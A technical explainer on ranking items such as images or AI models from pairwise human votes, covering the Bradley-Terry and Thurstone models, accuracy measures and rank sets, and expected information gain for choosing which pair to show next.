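# Active Sampling of Pairwise Human Comparisons for Ranking Items and Evaluating AI Models

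## Ranking items from pairwise judgements

Pairwise comparison measures things that no instrument can, such as the quality of a picture or the taste of a roast. People see two items at a time and pick the better one, and a statistical model uses their votes to give each item a score, which determines its rank. Active sampling aims to get that ranking from fewer votes by using the votes collected so far to choose which pair to show next.

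Suppose a researcher wants to rank 20 AI-generated images by asking people which of two looks better. There are 190 possible pairs. For n items, the number of pairs is n(n-1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n. With 40 images there are 780 pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950. Each pair also needs more than one vote, because people often disagree and the same person may answer differently a week later.

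### Comparing and scoring

The researcher could instead ask everyone to rate the images from 1 to 5, which takes only 20 answers per person, but people use such scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of judgements of image aesthetics, annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme ratings (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Training helps, but *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) points out that a person's scale can still shift from one day to the next. It gives the example of LIVE, a popular set of distorted photographs. Its creators collected ratings in seven sessions, each with a single type of distortion, and then had to run eight more experiments to align the seven scales.

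Comparing two items requires no scale, and there is decent evidence that people make fewer mistakes when comparing than when giving numbers. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned to give numbers or compare pairs. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, then counted the errors, or the disagreements in the two tasks that had no correct answer. Direct comparisons produced fewer errors or disagreements on all seven tasks. For distances between cities, people's numbers put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, while direct comparisons got 17% wrong. The gap was much smaller for counts of spelling mistakes, at 46% against 40%. Comparing was also faster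 on every task, though this may be partly because each comparison replaced two numbers.

Comparisons can be more accurate than scores because people do not compare two things by first scoring each and then subtracting. This is a little surprising, since a number between 0 and 100 carries more information than a single better-or-worse answer, and anyone can turn two numbers into a comparison afterwards. Each vote still carries at most one bit, however, and in a later version of the analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), comparing gives the smaller final error only when its noise is far enough below the noise of scoring. Shah and colleagues advised trying both methods on a few items with known answers to see which works better.

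High agreement between voters can also be misleading. Annotators in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) agreed on 95% of their pairwise votes, but many of the pairs were far apart in quality, so the votes on them were predictable and added little information.

### Two models of a noisy vote

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, proposed an explanation of why votes vary. The quality that a person perceives in an item fluctuates around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and the person votes for whichever item seems better at that moment. The vote therefore changes often when two items are close in quality and rarely when they are far apart.

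In the simplest version, which he called Case V, the perceived quality of every item follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and the fluctuations of different items are independent. The difference between two such quantities is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2. Write $s_i$ for the score of item i, meaning its typical perceived quality, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. Then

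$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry model puts a logistic function in place of the normal one:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_j-s_i}}$$

The table gives the win probabilities for four score gaps. The Thurstone column uses the value of σ that makes the two models agree at a gap of 1.

| Score gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone | Bradley-Terry odds |
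|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 20 to 1 |

The two columns are nearly the same, and so are the resulting rankings. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) say in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the fitted models are usually very similar, and most later work uses whichever is more convenient. The probabilities rise more slowly as the gap grows. Going from a gap of 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the win rate, but going from 2 to 3 adds only 7. A small error in the observed win rate therefore causes a large error in the score when two items are far apart.

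Both models assume that a single number is enough to describe each item. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. People's actual preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, typically because the items differ in several respects and a different one decides each vote. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) drew on long experience with food and consumer tests and found that the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

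### Connected comparisons

The formulas depend only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the votes can determine the scores only up to an added constant, and a set of 20 images has 19 free parameters. Researchers usually fix the constant by setting one score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero.

The unit is a convention too. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk choose theirs so that when two items' scores differ by 1, the higher-scored item gets 75% of the votes. On the Elo scale from chess, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% win rate. *T2AV-Compass* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, also labels its scores Elo, but it multiplies the Bradley-Terry scores defined above by 400, so a 400-point gap there means a 73% win rate.

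A ranking also needs comparisons that link all the items. The comparison graph has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that voters have compared. If ten of the 20 images are portraits and ten are landscapes, and voters only compare images of the same type, the graph splits into two separate pieces. Raising all ten portrait scores by the same amount would then leave the fit unchanged, so no number of these votes could show whether the best portrait is better than the best landscape.

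In a connected graph, by contrast, two items can be meaningfully compared even if nobody has judged them side by side. Bradley gives the results of a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 votes, in which nobody compared the third version with the fourth. Both had been compared with the first and the second, though, and the fitted model gives the third a 62% chance of beating the fourth. Active sampling depends on this, because if votes on some pairs were useless for the rest, we would have to collect votes on all 190 pairs.

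Comparing 19 well-chosen pairs is enough to connect 20 images, but it does not guarantee usable scores. Hamilton and colleagues cite a stricter condition, which L. R. Ford published in 1957. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one in the other group. An image that has won all its votes breaks this condition. Raising its score always improves the fit to the votes, so its best-fitting score is infinite.

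### From votes to scores

The standard way to fit either model is maximum likelihood. Take any candidate set of scores. The model gives a probability for each vote that people actually cast, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the scores. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times i beat j and $p_{ij}$ is the model's probability of that result, then, leaving out a constant,

$$L(s) = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}}\,(1-p_{ij})^{\,c_{ji}}$$

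The estimate is the set of scores with the highest likelihood. It generally has no formula, so a computer improves a first guess step by step. The classic Bradley-Terry procedure, Zermelo's algorithm, works with the strengths $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$. It repeatedly replaces each strength by the item's total wins divided by the sum, over its opponents, of $n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the two items were compared. At the solution, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The procedure can be slow. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) studies a family of variants, one of which is typically much faster.

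Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give an example with three images, A, B and C, and 30 votes per pair. B beats A by 27 to 3, C beats B by 23 to 7, and C beats A by 30 to 0. On its own, the last result would put C infinitely far above A. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all 90 votes, with A's score fixed at zero, gives B a score of 2.47 and C a score of 3.79. These scores predict that B beats A 92% of the time (90% in the votes), C beats B 79% (77%) and C beats A 98% (100%). C's score stays finite because C sometimes lost to B, and B sometimes lost to A.

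These are still estimates from 90 votes, and an active method needs to know how far to trust them. The Bayesian way is to start with a prior, a probability distribution over the scores before any votes, and multiply it by the likelihood. After rescaling, the result is the posterior, the distribution over the scores given the votes so far. With a reasonable number of votes and a weak prior, it is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. Its width depends on how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. Li, Mantiuk and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid-MST*, a paper on active sampling, use this approximation. Applied to the three images, it gives:

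| Difference | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| C minus A | 3.79 | 0.68 |
| C minus B | 1.32 | 0.43 |

The last line shows that the gap between B and C is more certain than the position of either, because A is far below both and it is unclear from the votes how far. If A is really lower than the estimate, B and C are both further above it, and the gap between them hardly changes. A 95% interval for that gap runs from about 0.5 to 2.2, so C is very probably the better image, but its true win rate against B could be anywhere from 62% to 90%. Four times as many votes in the same proportions would halve the standard deviations.

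Some methods keep a simpler posterior. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) stores a mean and a variance for each score and ignores the correlations between scores. Its prior gives every score a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. This makes very large scores improbable, which also solves the problem of the unbeaten image. The bootstrap is another way to estimate the uncertainty. It draws a new set of votes at random from the old one, with repeats, and refits the model. Doing this many times shows how much the scores vary. *WorldBench* (2026) used the bootstrap on 360 votes from 12 volunteers. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, bootstrap intervals had the right width on average but could be too wide or too narrow in any one experiment, especially with few observers.

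### Full, random and active designs

The usual unit for counting comparisons is the standard trial, which for n items is n(n-1)/2 comparisons, enough to show every pair once. For 20 images, that is 190 comparisons. A method can use all 190 on just 50 pairs and never show the other 140.

A full design shows every pair equally often. Li and colleagues cite International Telecommunication Union recommendations that set a minimum of 15 standard trials for reliable results, or 2,850 votes for the 20 images. At ten seconds a vote, that would take about eight hours, much of it spent on pairs like the best image against the worst.

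A random design chooses which pairs to compare at random. *T2AV-Compass* had five models, and so ten possible pairs, and its annotators judged four random pairs for each of 50 prompts. AI Arena, a public platform described in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), shows users two anonymous images from randomly selected models, and each model in the report's comparison took part in at least 10,000 pairwise comparisons. Random designs are simple and need fewer judgements than comparing every pair, but they use as many judgements on obvious pairs as on close ones. Sometimes the researcher knows the likely order beforehand, for instance when the items are one photograph at several levels of compression, and can compare only neighbouring items.

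In an active design, the sampling policy (the rule that sets each pair's probability of being shown next) depends on earlier votes. Many active methods choose the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is how far a vote on that pair would move the posterior, averaged over the possible votes.

A method can collect votes sequentially or in batches. A sequential method picks one pair, waits for the vote, updates the posterior and picks again. Every choice uses all the votes so far, but with 50 people online, 49 of them would be waiting. A batch method hands out many pairs at once and updates when the votes come back. This suits crowdsourcing much better, but the method has to choose the whole batch before any of those votes come in.

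### A short history

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting specimens and children's drawings. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed what is now called the Bradley-Terry model to rank players in chess tournaments. His work drew little attention, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952 while working on taste tests. In one of their examples, two judges compare roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, and one judge's favorite is the pork that the other almost always rejected.

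Adaptive designs came much later. In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, Glickman and Jensen (2005) used Bayesian design to choose the pairs that maximised the expected gain in information from prior to posterior. They compared their method in simulations with random pairing and with a system used in chess tournaments. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) lists an earlier adaptive scheme, published by Revuelta and Ponsoda in 1998. In education, Alastair Pollitt promoted an adaptive method for assessing students' work, claiming that it achieved equal reliability with fewer judgements.

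Much of the later work on active sampling has come from image and video quality testing, where there are many versions to compare and each video takes time to watch. AI models are the latest items to be ranked from pairwise judgements. On public arenas, users compare the outputs of two anonymous models and vote, and the operators rank the models from the votes. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, the largest such arena for images has collected millions of votes on more than 50 models and ranks them with the Bradley-Terry model.

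## Measures of accuracy: score error, rank correlation and certified ranks

Researchers compare two sampling methods by giving both the same number of votes and checking which estimate comes closer to the truth. There are several ways to measure closeness, and which method does better can depend on the measure.

### Score error and correlation

Suppose n items have true scores $s_i$ and a method estimates them as $\hat s_i$. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of the errors:

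$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat s_i - s_i)^2}$$

Votes determine scores only up to an added constant, so researchers first shift both sets of scores to have the same average. RMSE depends on the unit of the scale, but not on which items have the errors or whether the errors change the order.

Pearson's correlation removes the unit. With $\bar s$ and $\bar{\hat s}$ for the two averages, it is

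$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat s_i - \bar{\hat s})(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat s_i - \bar{\hat s})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation equals 1 whenever the estimates lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the true scores. Estimates that double every gap between scores therefore have a perfect correlation, even though they predict an 88% win rate where the true rate is 73%.

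Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's correlation calculated on the ranks instead of the scores. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between an item's true and estimated rank, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs. If the estimate puts C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

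so a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order. When rankings contain ties, researchers often use a variant called tau-b, as in *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks.

Neither rank coefficient depends on the size of the gaps between scores. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a paper on evaluating machine translation, criticises Kendall's coefficient for this, because a tiny error that reverses the order of two translations of nearly equal quality can count as much as a serious mistake.

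One estimate can have a smaller score error than another but a lower rank correlation. For example, four items P, Q, R and S have true scores 0, 1, 1.1 and 3. Estimate X is 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 3, and estimate Y is 0, 1.1, 1.0 and 3.

| Measure | Estimate X | Estimate Y |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE after centring | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pearson | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Spearman | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kendall | 1 | 0.67 |

X has the right order but puts Q and R much too close to P. It predicts that Q beats P in 55% of votes, when the true figure is 73%. Y is nearly right everywhere, but it puts Q narrowly ahead of R when R is in fact narrowly ahead. Most people would probably prefer Y, but X scores higher on both rank coefficients.

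In tests, too, the best method depends on the measure. Li and colleagues simulated 60 items and counted how many votes several active methods needed to match a full design with 15 standard trials. Crowd-BT, which also estimates how reliable each voter is, needed 78% fewer votes than the full design to match its Kendall coefficient, but more votes to match its Pearson correlation or RMSE. Hodge-active needed 85% fewer votes on Kendall and 69% fewer on Pearson. Hybrid-MST did worse than Hodge-active on Kendall but better on Pearson and RMSE. Mikhailiuk and colleagues likewise found that methods based on information gain had lower RMSE than sorting methods but no clear advantage on Spearman, which makes sense because methods based on information gain aim for accurate scores.

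### Correlations near 1

Good methods soon reach correlations of 0.98 or more, and on an ordinary graph their curves then merge into one flat line. Many papers therefore plot the Fisher transformation of the correlation:

$$\operatorname{arctanh}(r) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

This transformation turns a correlation of 0.90 into 1.47, 0.98 into 2.30, 0.99 into 2.65 and 0.999 into 3.80. For correlations near 1, halving the distance to 1 adds about 0.35. Statisticians also use the transformation because sample correlations near 1 have a very skewed distribution, and the transformed values are closer to normal, with a more stable variance.

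On these graphs, the step from 0.99 to 0.999 takes up as much of the axis as the step from 0 to 0.82. With 20 images, one wrong pair out of 190 gives a Kendall coefficient of 0.989 and two give 0.979, so a visible gap between two curves can come from a single pair of images. A perfect order has no finite value on this scale. Both papers also stretch the RMSE axis. Mikhailiuk and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, and Li and colleagues plot -1/RMSE.

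### Scores, full order, top k and single best

The right measure depends on what the ranking is for. An engineer comparing ways to compress video needs to know how much quality each one loses. That requires the scores, so RMSE is the natural measure. For a league table the order matters, so Spearman or Kendall correlation is more suitable. Other people only want a shortlist of the top k items, or the single best one.

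Recovering the full order is the most demanding measure, because it requires getting every near-tie right. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated an arena with ten AI models and 10,000 votes per trial. Estimates from the votes alone had an RMSE of about 0.11, but they gave the exact order in only 29% of trials.

Identifying the top k items depends on separating item k from item k+1. One badly estimated score near this boundary can change the list even when the average error is low, as Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) point out in *Low Rank for Rank*. The number of comparisons required depends on the gap between the two items' scores. In *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022), Fan, Lou and colleagues prove a guarantee in which halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons.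 In the example above, the best item and the top three are easy to identify, but the top two are hard because Q and R are only 0.1 apart.

A method can have a high rank correlation and still be poor at identifying the best item. Suppose the five best of 20 images are so close that a method orders them at random, but gets every other pair right. On average 5 of the 190 pairs are wrong, so Kendall's coefficient is still about 0.95, although the method has only a one in five chance of naming the best image. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes a similar point about AI judges of search systems: adding systems of very different quality raises the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. One remedy, from *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025), is to calculate Kendall's coefficient only on pairs whose scores differ by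 less than some threshold.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, raise the opposite complaint. They argue that close pairs dominate the usual checks on AI judges, such as how often a judge agrees with people on a pair, even though errors on close pairs do little damage to the overall ranking. A capable judge can therefore look poor. Both complaints seem right for different purposes, because errors on close pairs hardly affect the overall ranking but can change which item comes first. Reporting accuracy separately for close and distant pairs would partly address both.

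### Rank sets

A live experiment has no true ranking to compare with, but researchers can use rank sets to work out which parts of the ranking the votes have settled. An item's rank set is the range of ranks that the data have not ruled out at a stated confidence, usually 95%.

Comparing items by checking whether their separate score intervals overlap wastes information. For images B and C in the previous section, the 95% intervals around their scores overlap (1.3 to 3.7 and 2.5 to 5.1), even though the interval for the gap between the scores excludes zero. According to *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026), rank sets based on separate score intervals can be too wide or miss the true rank more often than they should.

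Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, start from the differences instead. Their intervals have to be simultaneous, meaning there is a 95% chance that all of them are right at once. If each of the 190 pairwise differences between 20 images had an ordinary 95% interval, nine or ten intervals would be wrong on average.

The solution is to widen every interval by the same factor. A guide to the authors' software, *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), explains how to find it:

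1. Estimate the variances of the scores and the correlations between them.
2. Simulate many sets of random errors with those variances and correlations.
3. In each set, find the largest error in any difference, measured in standard deviations of that difference.
4. Take the value that this largest error exceeds in only 5% of the sets, and extend every interval by that many standard deviations on each side.

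For 20 independent and equally precise scores, 95% intervals that cover all the pairwise differences at once must extend about 3.5 standard errors on either side of each estimated difference, compared with 1.96 for a single interval. If a researcher wants the rank of only one image, the intervals need to cover just its 19 differences, and about 2.9 standard errors is enough.

If the interval for the difference between two items' scores excludes zero, the item with the higher estimated score is certified as better. An item with a others certified as better and b others certified as worse has a rank set running from a+1 to n-b, where n is the number of items.

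Suppose estimate Y has simultaneous intervals of ±0.5 on every difference, and estimate X, which came from fewer votes, has intervals of ±1.

| Item | True rank | Rank set from Y | Rank set from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Q | 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| P | 4 | 4 | 2 to 4 |

Y has Q and R in the wrong order, but this does no harm, because the researcher would not claim to know their order. The result is a partial order, with S at the top, P at the bottom and the middle two unresolved. X has all four in the right order, but its votes are only enough to certify that S is best. Separating Q from R would take intervals narrower than ±0.1, which would require more than 25 times as many votes as Y had, given the same mix of pairs. An active method could do it with fewer by concentrating on that pair. No number of votes could separate two items that were exactly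 equal, so *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) assigns tied items a shared set of ranks.

Rank sets can also be used to certify a shortlist. An item is certified as in the top k if the worst rank in its set is k or better, and as out if its best rank is worse than k. With Y, S is certified as in the top two and P as out, while Q and R remain undecided. The shortlist is every item not certified as out, here S, Q and R, and it contains the whole true top two with at least 95% confidence. Fan and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know how many applicants it must hire to be sure of getting all the best ones.

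Rank sets computed from real data are often wide. Avelar Menendez and colleagues analysed about 140,000 arena votes and ranked ten AI models for different kinds of prompt. For prompts tagged only as mathematics, Qwen-Max came first, but its rank set was 1 to 7. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a rank set of 1 to 29. Rank sets get wider when the list is long. When Mogstad and colleagues ranked areas of the United States by social mobility, the rank sets were small for the 50 most populous areas but much less informative when the ranking covered every area.

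Certification can also guide the sampling. Sargent and colleagues tested a policy that, nine times out of ten, picked a pair with at least one model that had been neither certified as the best nor ruled out. After 10,000 votes, the policy had correctly certified the best model and ruled out the other nine in 52% of trials, compared with 38% for uniform sampling. Their intervals correct for unequal sampling. Without this correction, active sampling can make their coverage unreliable.

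### What counts as the truth

RMSE and the correlations require true scores, which are unknown for real items such as photographs. Researchers can instead invent the scores and simulate the votes with a model. Mikhailiuk and colleagues drew 20 scores at random from 0 to 20, 0 to 5 or 0 to 1, and ran each simulation 100 times.

The choice of range matters a lot. In their model, a gap of 1 gives a 76% win rate. The typical gap between neighbours in the widest range is about 1, and they describe ordering those items as trivial. The best methods all score above 0.99 on Spearman correlation there. In the narrowest range, a gap of 1 is the largest possible, so even the worst item gets at least 24% of the votes against the best.

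In a simulation, researchers know the true scores exactly and can test any number of items. But the simulated voters usually follow the same model that the method assumes, so they never have circular preferences or get bored. Li and colleagues made their Hybrid-MST simulation a little harder by giving each item its own amount of noise and reversing 10% of the votes.

Researchers can instead replay a real experiment in which people compared every pair. They fit scores to all the votes and treat those scores as the truth. The method being tested then chooses pairs as if the experiment were new, and a computer draws each vote according to how often real people preferred each item. Mikhailiuk and colleagues did this with a set of 100 images, using 40 at a time, and with sets of 16 distorted versions of a video.

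Replays use people's actual preferences, including any that do not fit the model, but the "true" scores they compare against are only estimates. In the image data, each pair had just five votes. An image that would win 90% of the time against another has a 59% chance of winning all five, and in the replay it would then never lose to that image. The video data have less of this problem, with 32 votes per pair. The "true" scores also come from fitting a model, so if the model doesn't describe people's preferences correctly, a method can score perfectly by reproducing its errors. Replays also require a complete set of comparisons, which limits them to fairly small experiments, while active sampling is most useful for large ones.

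Sargent and colleagues combined the two approaches. They took real answers from ten AI models to about 64,000 prompts and replaced human voters with a reward model, an AI system trained to predict human preferences. The reward model could compare every pair of answers to every prompt, so the true scores were known without sampling error. Unlike people, however, it always gives the same verdict on the same two answers.

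## The information expected from one comparison

An active method must assign a value to every possible comparison before anyone makes it. That value depends on how noisy a vote on the pair would be and how uncertain the gap between the two scores still is.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely a vote lets us estimate the difference between two items' scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, let p be the probability that item i beats item j. The log-likelihood of one vote is log p if i wins and log(1-p) if i loses. Both are functions of the score difference and curve downwards by the same amount, p(1-p), which is the Fisher information. The greater the curvature, the narrower the range of score differences that fit the votes well. After m votes on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$.

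| Score gap | Win probability | Fisher information per vote | Votes needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 238 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 553 |

A vote on two evenly matched images therefore carries more than five times as much information about their gap as a vote on two images that are 3 apart. The adaptive schemes that *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* lists all rely on this by scheduling comparisons between items of similar strength.

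A distant pair can be a better choice than a close one if the close pair is already well measured. Suppose the estimated gap between two images is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Precision is one over the variance, so it is 25, and one more vote adds about 0.25. This lowers the standard deviation by 0.5%. Now take two images with an estimated gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A vote on them adds only 0.045 to a precision of 1, but it lowers the standard deviation by 2.2%. The distant pair is therefore the better choice, even though each vote on it carries much less Fisher information.

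Using the Fisher information to choose pairs is also circular, because it depends on p, which depends on the scores that the experiment is meant to find. The thesis *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* deals with this by working in stages and planning each one with the estimates from earlier stages. But early estimates can be badly wrong, and a method that treats them as exact may use many votes on pairs whose scores only appear close. The selection algorithm in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2020) takes the uncertainty of the scores into account.

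### Expected information gain

Expected information gain (EIG) handles noise and uncertainty together. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If f is the current distribution of the gap g, and f(g|y) is the updated distribution after a vote y, the divergence is

$$D = \int f(g \mid y)\,\log\frac{f(g \mid y)}{f(g)}\,dg$$

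The divergence D is zero if the vote leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as the updated distribution shifts or narrows. Nobody knows the vote in advance, so the method calculates D for each possible result and averages the two values, weighted by how likely each result is.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, trace the idea to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work. They show that many recent selection rules, including some that look quite different, approximate it or a closely related quantity.

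Li and colleagues turn the definition into something a computer can evaluate quickly. They treat the gap between items i and j as normally distributed. Its mean is the difference between the estimated scores, and its variance is

$$s^2 = \operatorname{var}(s_i) + \operatorname{var}(s_j) - 2\operatorname{cov}(s_i, s_j)$$

Averaging D over the two possible votes gives the EIG, which they call U:

$$U = \sum_y P(y)\int f(g \mid y)\,\log\frac{f(g \mid y)}{f(g)}\,dg$$

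By Bayes' rule, f(g|y)/f(g) equals P(y|g)/P(y), and P(y)f(g|y) equals P(y|g)f(g). Substituting both gives

$$U = \int f(g)\sum_y P(y \mid g)\,\log\frac{P(y \mid g)}{P(y)}\,dg$$

For a known gap, the two votes have probabilities p and q = 1-p. Since the gap is uncertain, the overall probabilities of the two votes are the averages E[p] and E[q], taken over the current distribution of the gap. The result is

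$$U = E[p\log p] + E[q\log q] - E[p]\log E[p] - E[q]\log E[q]$$

The last two terms, with their minus signs, are the entropy of the vote, which measures how uncertain its result is now. The first two are the negative of the average entropy that would remain if the gap were known exactly. So U is the uncertainty about the vote minus the part that is due to noise. With natural logarithms, one vote can yield at most log 2, or about 0.693, which equals one bit.

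Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the same rearrangement for a wider class of problems. They describe it as looking for the question on which the plausible parameter values give the most conflicting predictions. The rearrangement also saves a lot of computation. With 20 images, the original definition needs 380 hypothetical posteriors, one for each possible vote on each of the 190 pairs, while the rearranged version needs only the current posterior.

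In these models, a vote depends on the scores only through the gap between the two items compared, so the information it carries about that gap is all the information it carries about the full set of scores. Considering only that gap is therefore enough, even though the vote can change the estimates of all 20 scores. Which scores to update after the vote is a separate question.

### Calculating the gain

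The averages in U have no exact formula, so Li and colleagues use Gauss-Hermite quadrature, which replaces an integral over a normal distribution with a weighted sum. For any function h of the gap, with $\hat g$ as its estimated value,

$$E[h(g)] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sum_{k=1}^{30} w_k\, h\!\left(\hat g + \sqrt{2}\,s\,x_k\right)$$

The 30 points $x_k$ are the roots of the 30th Hermite polynomial, and each has a fixed weight $w_k$. The same points and weights work for every pair, so the computer finds them only once. A 30-point rule is exact when h is a polynomial of degree 59 or less, and functions like p log p are smooth enough for the error to be tiny. For 20 images, the computer evaluates each function 5,700 times, which is trivial. For the Thurstone model, Houlsby and colleagues avoid numerical integration by approximating the noise term with a bell-shaped curve, which loses at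 most 0.27% in accuracy.

When s is small, there is a much simpler approximation. The entropy of a vote, as a function of p, has curvature -1/(p(1-p)), so averaging over a small spread in p loses about var(p)/(2p(1-p)). A small change in the gap changes p by p(1-p) times as much, which makes var(p) about s²p²(1-p)². Putting these together,

$$U \approx \frac{s^2\,p(1-p)}{2}$$

The information expected from one comparison is half the variance of the gap between the two items' scores times the Fisher information, so doubling the standard deviation of the gap makes a comparison four times as informative.

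The next table gives the full calculation for four pairs.

| Estimated gap | s | Uncertainty about the vote | Noise if the gap were known | U | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.599 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.252 | 0.223 | 0.029 | 0.023 |

The best choice is the close pair with the uncertain gap. The next best is the distant pair with the uncertain gap, which is expected to give about six times as much information as the close pair that is already well measured.

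This is because the worse-rated image in the distant, uncertain pair has a 7% chance of winning, which would cut the estimated gap from 3 to about 2.1. A win for the better-rated image would raise the estimate only to 3.06. For the close, well-measured pair, either vote would move the estimate by only 0.02.

When s is 1, the approximation is a third too high for the close pair and a fifth too low for the distant one. It still ranks the four pairs correctly, but relying on it would be risky early in an experiment, when most gaps are very uncertain.

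### Nearest pairs, uncertain pairs and optimal designs

Several simpler rules resemble EIG but can choose different pairs. One is to compare the two items with the closest estimated scores. In the table, this rule rates the first two pairs equally, although one has 19 times the EIG of the other. The rule may also keep choosing two images that are truly equal, because their estimated gap stays near zero however many votes they receive.

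Choosing the pair whose vote is hardest to predict has the same problem. Houlsby and colleagues discuss a method of this kind, maximum entropy sampling, which suits problems where every measurement is equally noisy, but some votes are noisier than others. In classification, the method can keep selecting cases where the answer is mostly noise, because it does not separate uncertainty about the model from noise in the answers. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain gap has the opposite problem, because it ignores the Fisher information of a vote and so treats the two pairs with s = 1 as equally good.

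In the related field of experimental design, statisticians add up the Fisher information from all the planned votes to form an information matrix, whose inverse is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated scores. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region for the scores. An A-optimal design minimizes the total variance of the estimated scores.

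Choosing the pair with the largest EIG is nearly the same as choosing the next vote by D-optimality. One more vote on a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + s²p(1-p). The entropy of a normal posterior falls by half the logarithm of this factor, which for small s is about s²p(1-p)/2, the approximation above. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment*, a study on marking students' work, builds an adaptive design on D-optimality. In simulations, its estimates of script quality were similar to those from a full set of comparisons, with far fewer votes.

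A-optimality can select a different pair. The three images from the first section illustrate this, with 30 votes on each pair. C is the best, and A is well below the other two. The last column assumes that the scores are centred to sum to zero.

| Pair | Estimated gap | s | U | Fall in total variance from one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1.32 | 0.43 | 0.015 | 0.9% |
| A and B | 2.47 | 0.61 | 0.014 | 1.7% |
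| A and C | 3.79 | 0.68 | 0.006 | 0.7% |

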